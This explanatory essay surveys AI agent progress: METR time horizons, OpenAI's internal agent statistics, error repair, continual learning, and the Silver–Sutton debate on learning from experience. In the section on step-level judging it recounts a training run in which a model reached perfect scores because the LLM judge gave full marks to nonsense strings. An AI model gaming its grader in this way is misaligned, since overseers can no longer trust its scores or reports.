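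METR concedes much of Witkin's point about realism, which comes from Kwa and colleagues' own list of differences between the test tasks and real work. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole and not just by whether it passes an automatic test. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. These objections weaken any claim about jobs in general, but they cannot account for such large growth on well-specified software tasks, because the tasks were just as tidy when GPT-4's horizon was only four minutes.

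METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit what one would expect from training with verifiable rewards, since no program can quickly check whether a research question was worth asking.

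### Agents at work in OpenAI and Google

AI companies can evaluate agents on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) analysed tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

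A researcher may intervene to change the request rather than to fix a problem. Even so, the finding qualifies OpenAI's announcement in the same report that it now had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition even if people correct it several times a day. Only a minimal share of the text the agents produced was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

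OpenAI updated these figures in November, this time giving the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The share depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with broader categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

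| Kind of work | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Some of the improvement may have come from OpenAI's staff changing which tasks they hand over, a possibility the company itself warned about, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). People who learn what agents are good at will send them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. Better agents can also lead people to assign harder tasks, which lowers the success rate. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

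The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), used these data to argue that the popular charts badly overstate what agents can do. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He gives about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He calculates that METR's scale would predict horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, given their models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability.

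However, METR and the companies measure hours differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four, which messier work might explain. The predictions are also extrapolations, since METR had not measured these models on its old task set.

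Naam's choice of the 80% point matters too. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. A rough fit of METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages, treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, suggests what happened:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 51 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

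On these figures, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Two points aren't enough to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% figures extrapolate it to tasks much shorter than those in either group, but the October figure happens to match Naam's. If the pattern is real, agents have become much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Naam would then be right that people can't yet leave agents alone with routine work, and METR that the tasks agents can finish are quickly getting longer.

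### Faster research without autonomous researchers

An agent that needs help can still save a lot of time. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

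People at Anthropic told METR that research had sped up mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, takes it as evidence that AI systems may be less than a year from improving themselves without people. The report supports the speed-up better than that forecast, because a doubling achieved while researchers direct the work doesn't show what would happen if they stopped. Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and the index behind the estimate consists of easily verified tasks.

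At OpenAI, too, the central ideas came mostly from people. Infobae reported that the pre-training researchers for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they identified as central. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

METR has also tested how well agents do research alone, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve the record further. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

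METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain. It uses this to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person gets more improvement for the money than the agent does. The highest horizon was $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but found that most of them adjusted existing settings. He singled out one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 as clever.

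The contest covers research that is very easy to check, since timing shows whether an idea works. After 78 records, contestants had probably already found the easy improvements. The volunteers METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The models METR tested now have stronger successors.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Even at 99% accuracy per step, an agent that can't repair its errors will probably fail somewhere in 100 steps. Few workers are much more accurate than that at every small step, and people finish long projects because they catch most of their mistakes. If $\epsilon$ is the chance of an error at each step and $r$ the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs, its chance of completing $n$ steps is

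$$P = \big(1 - \epsilon(1-r)\big)^n$$

Here are the results for an error rate of 1% per step, assuming that errors are independent and repairs cost nothing:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can work ten times as long as one that repairs none, with the same chance of success. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

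In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd relays an argument that this could make horizons grow faster than exponentially, because an agent that has learned to plan and correct errors over tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. The formula is consistent with this, since task length matters less as $r$ approaches 100%, but it assumes that the agent checks its thousandth step as carefully as its first.

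*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents in long data-analysis sessions, where they answered a series of requests and kept their code and results from one request to the next. On average, agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. The paper suggests that agents explore and check less as they come to rely on their earlier work, which makes early errors harder to find. Some of the drop could be ordinary efficiency, because agents don't need to load and clean the same data again.

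The researchers also reset the environment once, partway through each task. Agents did better with the reset on tasks where they had gotten less than 30% of the later requests right without it, and worse on tasks where they had gotten more than 70% right. A reset removes good work as well as bad, so an agent would need to judge which it has. Chance may exaggerate the pattern, because the researchers grouped tasks by their results without a reset, and tasks that went unusually badly once would tend to go better on a second run anyway.

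Accumulated mistakes can't be the only reason long tasks fail. If they were, and they occurred at a steady rate, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes instead of 27. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that some tasks fail because the model doesn't know how to approach them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Careful checking could help with the mixed group, but it won't do much when the model doesn't know where to start.

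Agents are also inconsistent at everyday errands. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* cites TechCrunch's report on ShellBench, which has agents handle emails, calendars and bills and runs each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. One success therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will do the same job well the next time.

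### Sessions that carry on from task to task

Most tests give an agent a clean start on every task, whereas an agent in an office finds the files, notes and mistakes it left the day before. Froger and colleagues studied this difference in *No Reset* (2026). According to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, they turned two existing tests, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which history, memory, files and earlier actions carried forward. Agents that did well on single tasks became less reliable on these sequences.

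Froger and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on whole sequences, so the agent could learn how its earlier actions affect later tasks. Voss writes that this made agents more reliable in continuous sessions, including on kinds of tasks not used in training, but doesn't give the size of either effect. The idea is close to DAgger's. An agent trained only from clean starts never has to deal with problems left by its own earlier work, just as ALVINN's recordings never showed the van off-centre.

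Experiments with robots show a similar result. *CRONOS* (2026) trained two robot-control networks, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, either the usual way, with frequent resets, or in long stretches without them. Each network then had to perform four tasks in a row. The training method made little difference on the first task. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training without resets and 26% after the usual training, while SpatialVLA succeeded 33% and 18% of the time. By the fourth task, training without resets had nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and nearly tripled SpatialVLA's. The advantage appeared only when the robot had to start from a scene it had left itself, and it also held for task sequences the networks had not trained on.

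Keeping earlier work is less clearly useful to research agents. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five agents that kept their state between tasks with the same agents starting fresh. With saved state, all five made faster progress on average within a fixed budget, mainly because they reached a first valid solution sooner. Their final results were not consistently better. After the researchers allowed for the earlier start and the quality of the first solution, no agent still had an advantage, so the saved state had helped the agents start but had not made them better at improving a solution.

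## The Era of Experience proposal and the dispute over goals and continual learning

Agents can build on earlier work by saving files and notes, but David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want agents that keep learning from the results of their own actions for years. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that data from such experience will eventually dwarf the human data used today. People who agree that current systems fall short still disagree about what is missing and whether a language model is a sensible place to start.

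### What Silver and Sutton propose

Silver and Sutton accept that a system can become competent at many things by imitating people, but imitation can't supply a proof that no one has found yet. They also claim that most of the human data that could improve a strong model has been used or soon will be, and that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing". They give no measurements for this. The rapid gains since then don't refute the claim about supervised learning, because developers also trained the leading models with reward.

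The proposal's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result supports learning from experience, but AlphaProof also had human proofs to start from and a proof checker that supplied reliable rewards.

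The paper asks for four changes:

1. An agent should learn over one long stream of experience, often lasting years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
2. It should act on the world directly, for example by running code or controlling laboratory equipment, as well as exchanging text with a user.
3. Its rewards should come from measured consequences. A cake recipe should earn its reward from people who ate the cake, because an expert who only reads the recipe may reject a good idea.
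4. It should plan by predicting what its actions will do, and its reasoning need not follow human forms of thought. A model that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might explain physics through spirits, and only contact with the world could correct it.

The user would still choose the goal. If someone asks for help getting fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then change how it combines them when the user complains of exhaustion. Silver and Sutton admit that this doesn't guarantee a good result. The approach also depends on the user noticing a problem in time.

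Agents in 2026 already run code, and many have been trained on tasks with checkable results. The first change is the furthest from current practice, because developers usually stop updating a network's weights before release.

### Whether reward is enough

The proposal builds on *Reward Is Enough* (2021), which Silver and Sutton wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. Sutton's slides for the Deep RL Course quote its central claim, that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". *Reward Is Enough* argues that even a simple goal requires many skills in a complicated world. A squirrel that gets a reward only for eating nuts does better if it can climb, remember where it buried them and predict what other squirrels will do. A good enough learner would pick up these skills without separate training for each.

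One objection is that a single number can't express every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises this objection against the related hypothesis that maximising reward can capture all goals and purposes. It cites a proof that a standard reward function can represent a set of preferences only if they meet five conditions. One is that any two outcomes can be ranked against each other, which excludes a goal that treats happiness and justice as incomparable.

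Another condition excludes some common attitudes to risk. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If $u_1$ and $u_5$ are the values of the two prizes and nothing is worth 0, these choices require

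$$0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.11\,u_1 < 0.10\,u_5$$

No pair of values satisfies both. One could reply that such preferences are a mistake. The objection also concerns what a designer can ask for more than how capable an agent can become, since an agent might learn a great deal while pursuing an imperfect reward. Abel and colleagues want to keep reward while recognising what it leaves out.

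The bigger difficulty for the 2021 claim is practical. Silver and Sutton write that a single reward may be sufficient if it is "optimised with great effectiveness", but an agent that starts with no knowledge may never find the reward.

### Starting from human data

Andrej Karpathy ran into this problem as an early researcher at OpenAI, while working on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy*, that an agent that starts by pressing keys at random gets rewards too rarely to learn, however much computing it uses. Developers now build such agents on language models, which have already learned roughly what a search box is for. GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group fails.

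Sutton doesn't object in principle to starting with human knowledge. But he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that in practice researchers become attached to that knowledge and lose out to methods that improve with more computing, a pattern he calls the "bitter lesson". AlphaGo Zero is a good example, but it had exact rules, a perfect simulator and an opponent of its own strength, and an agent using a web page has none of these. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier game-playing methods didn't carry over from closed problems to open-ended ones.

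Sutton also appeals to animals, arguing that nobody shows an infant which muscles to move and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Karpathy replies that a newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution built that ability in, and he regards pre-training as a crude substitute for evolution. Patel objects that evolution supplies a way of learning more than it supplies knowledge. Karpathy partly agrees, and would like to remove much of what language models have memorised while keeping their methods of solving problems.

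The agents that now write software and play unfamiliar games all began with pre-training. Showing that pre-training is unnecessary would require an agent that learned from scratch to match them across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks at a comparable cost.

### Whether a language model has a goal

Sutton argues that a language model has no goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change the world. Without a goal, he says, there is no right thing to say, so there is nothing to test the model's knowledge against. Patel objects that models trained to solve Olympiad problems seem to have the goal of getting them right. Sutton concedes that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He considers this a special case because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, but has to learn from observation how the physical world behaves.

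The concession is important because Sutton's description fits pre-training much better than the reinforcement learning that often follows it. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports a related argument he made in June 2026, that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. In mathematics, a proof checker can evaluate them. The argument is stronger where no such checker exists. For example, METR's staff did not find any of the AI evaluations designed by models useful.

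Training a tutoring agent on pupils' later exam results could test whether verifiable rewards extend to the empirical world. If the agent taught new pupils better than one trained on experts' opinions of its lessons, the reply to Sutton would apply beyond maths and code.

Sutton also says that language models aren't surprised by events, meaning that they don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel answered that a model often notices a mistake partway through a problem and tries another approach. Sutton is right about the model's network, and Patel is right about its behavior during a task. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games as it played, but its network stayed the same. A footnote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* counts adaptation as reinforcement learning whether an agent updates its network or uses feedback in its context, so by that definition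 Astra did learn from experience.

### One bit per attempt

Karpathy is happy to start from a language model but thinks that reward for a final result teaches very little, which he describes as "sucking supervision through a straw". If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula, so longer tasks give less information for the same amount of work.

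| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per 1,000 tokens if the attempt has 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.0047 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.0008 |

Reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially with little information. DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training, so checking whether they were correct supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Yet its score on the 2024 AIME rose about fivefold. This makes sense if the base model already had useful methods and training mostly selected among them, because 20 bits are enough to pick one option out of a million.

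Learning a new fact by trial and error is far less efficient than being told it. A four-digit door code contains about 13 bits of information. Someone who hears the code knows it at once, but an agent that learns only whether each guess opened the door needs about 5,000 guesses on average.

Sutton answers that an agent should learn from everything it observes, with reward as a small but crucial part. An agent that learns to predict what follows its actions can learn from every step. A value function also helps when rewards are distant. A start-up may take ten years to succeed or fail, but winning a first customer raises the estimated chance of success, and that rise can reinforce the actions that led to it. This requires a good estimate, though, and few founders see enough start-ups through to the end to learn one from their own results.

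Developers have also tried having a language model judge each step of an answer. Karpathy describes a training run in which the scores suddenly became perfect because the judge was giving full marks to nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh". Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the model being trained may then find another that works. Karpathy thinks this method may work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for hundreds.

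His criticism therefore applies to training that uses only final results. Researchers could test how much the other observations help by giving two agents the same number of long attempts, training both on success or failure, and training one of them to also predict what follows each action. If both did equally well on new tasks, the extra information would matter less than Sutton expects.

### World models for planning

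Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, thinks that language models lack a world model suitable for planning. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed an agent that predicts the effects of its actions in an abstract form that omits unpredictable details. It would then search for actions whose predicted effects meet its objective. A language model instead produces one token after another, and LeCun thinks it learns too little about the physical world from text alone. Sutton similarly says that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

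As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on planning competition problems, or with the programs Astra wrote to predict how a game would respond. But those tasks have exact rules and text descriptions, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can predict what happens when a robot pulls a plate from the bottom of a stack.

LeCun's group at Meta tested his approach on robots with V-JEPA 2 (2025). The model learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It then planned short tasks, such as picking up an object and moving it, in laboratories that were not in its training data. A learned model of this kind can therefore support planning, at least for short tasks. A direct comparison with a language-model agent would give both systems the same unfamiliar objects and check their predictions and their success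 at the task.

In 2026, Sutton went further, saying in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the field has no example of a system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there may be a counterexample. MuZero is a clear counterexample. Khurram Javed, his former student, narrowed the claim to models with abstractions that the agent discovered itself. A person planning a trip thinks about taking a flight to another city, not about each muscle movement, while MuZero's model predicts one action at a time.

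### Learning after deployment

Defenders of language models reply that an agent can keep new information in its context and notes. One reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the whole system can learn continually even if the language model doesn't change. Karpathy compares the context to working memory and the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago.

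According to Patel, a version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per token of training text but uses 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much. This ratio compares storage space rather than knowledge, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits regardless of the memory it uses. Still, it fits Karpathy's observation that a model answers questions about a book much better when the chapter is in its context.

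Notes are good for facts such as a door code, but skills are harder to write down. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, and a note telling them to watch their feet would hardly be enough. It takes them two or three years to learn to walk that way.

The simplest way to change a network after release is to train it on each new example, but this can make it worse at tasks it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model predicts how many days clients take to reply by adding two weights, one that applies to all clients and one that applies only to a new client. The weights start at 2 and 0. The new client takes 4 days, so the error is 2. With a step size of 0.5 for both, each weight rises by 1. The prediction for the new client is now 4 days, which is correct, but the prediction for everyone else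 has risen from 2 days to 3. With step sizes of 0.01 for the shared weight and 0.99 for the other, the prediction for the new client is still 4 days, but the prediction for everyone else rises only to 2.02.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and wants a network to learn a separate step size for every weight, since nobody could set them all by hand. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety a network starts with. He and his colleagues have published this second method as continual backprop. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new language model from scratch to use these methods, rather than apply them to an existing one. It is therefore still a prediction that they would cure forgetting in models of that size.

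At least two commercial models change after release. According to Javed, the code editor Cursor collects data from many users of its Tab and Composer models and updates the weights in large batches. He counts this as continual learning, but anything specific that one user tries to teach the model has to compete with everyone else's data. The training on long sequences in *CRONOS* and in Froger and colleagues' work prepares a network for continuous work but doesn't show it learning during that work.

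A long trial could settle how much frozen weights matter. Two copies of one model would do the same job for several months with equal computing budgets. Both would keep notes, and one would also update its weights. If the copy with frozen weights did as well on new tasks, Sutton's objection would be much weaker. The trial would also have to test old skills, in case the updates had damaged them.

### What the critics are building

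Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that the company wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". In an interview quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compared human data to fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to renewable energy.

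By April, the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established commercial product (Exame, *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA*, 2026). Since then, it has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026) and added six people it calls cofounders (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, 2026). The funding and hiring show that investors take the idea seriously, but they aren't evidence that it works.

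Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in 2026. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that they want an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Javed says running a trillion-parameter network on so little power is impossible with current technology, but he thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

The lab's name echoes OaK, a design Sutton presented in 2025. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every part of the agent learns continually, and the agent keeps creating its own abstractions. It picks out a feature of its situation, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, and learns how to do so. It also learns a model of what happens when it carries out the task, and plans with that model. LeCun has also left his employer to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which develops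 world models.

### Who chooses the goal

OaK would choose many of its own subgoals, but not its final goal. Suppose a user asks an agent for help learning Spanish, and the agent's reward depends on the user's exam results. Raising those results is the goal the agent is given. The agent might decide to teach the past tense first, which is a subgoal. It would be choosing a final goal only if it decided for itself whether the user's Spanish was worth improving.

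Silver and Sutton use "autonomous" for agents that act and learn without step-by-step human guidance, set subgoals and pursue aims that users can direct. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary, such as winning for a chess program or perhaps nuts for a squirrel. He would add a reward for understanding the environment, but the designer would still supply it. People also fix the basic objectives in LeCun's design. Karpathy compares a useful agent to an employee or an intern, and describes autonomy as a slider that people move as they hand over more work. OpenAI's count of the tasks its agents complete on their own also measures how well they pursue given goals.

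Neither the critics nor the defenders are asking for a system that chooses its own final goals. An agent may still take actions its user never wanted as steps towards the result it was assigned. Silver and Sutton warn that agents working alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in. Unwanted behaviour would be better evidence that an agent has a final goal of its own if it continued after it no longer helped with any assigned task or brought any reward.
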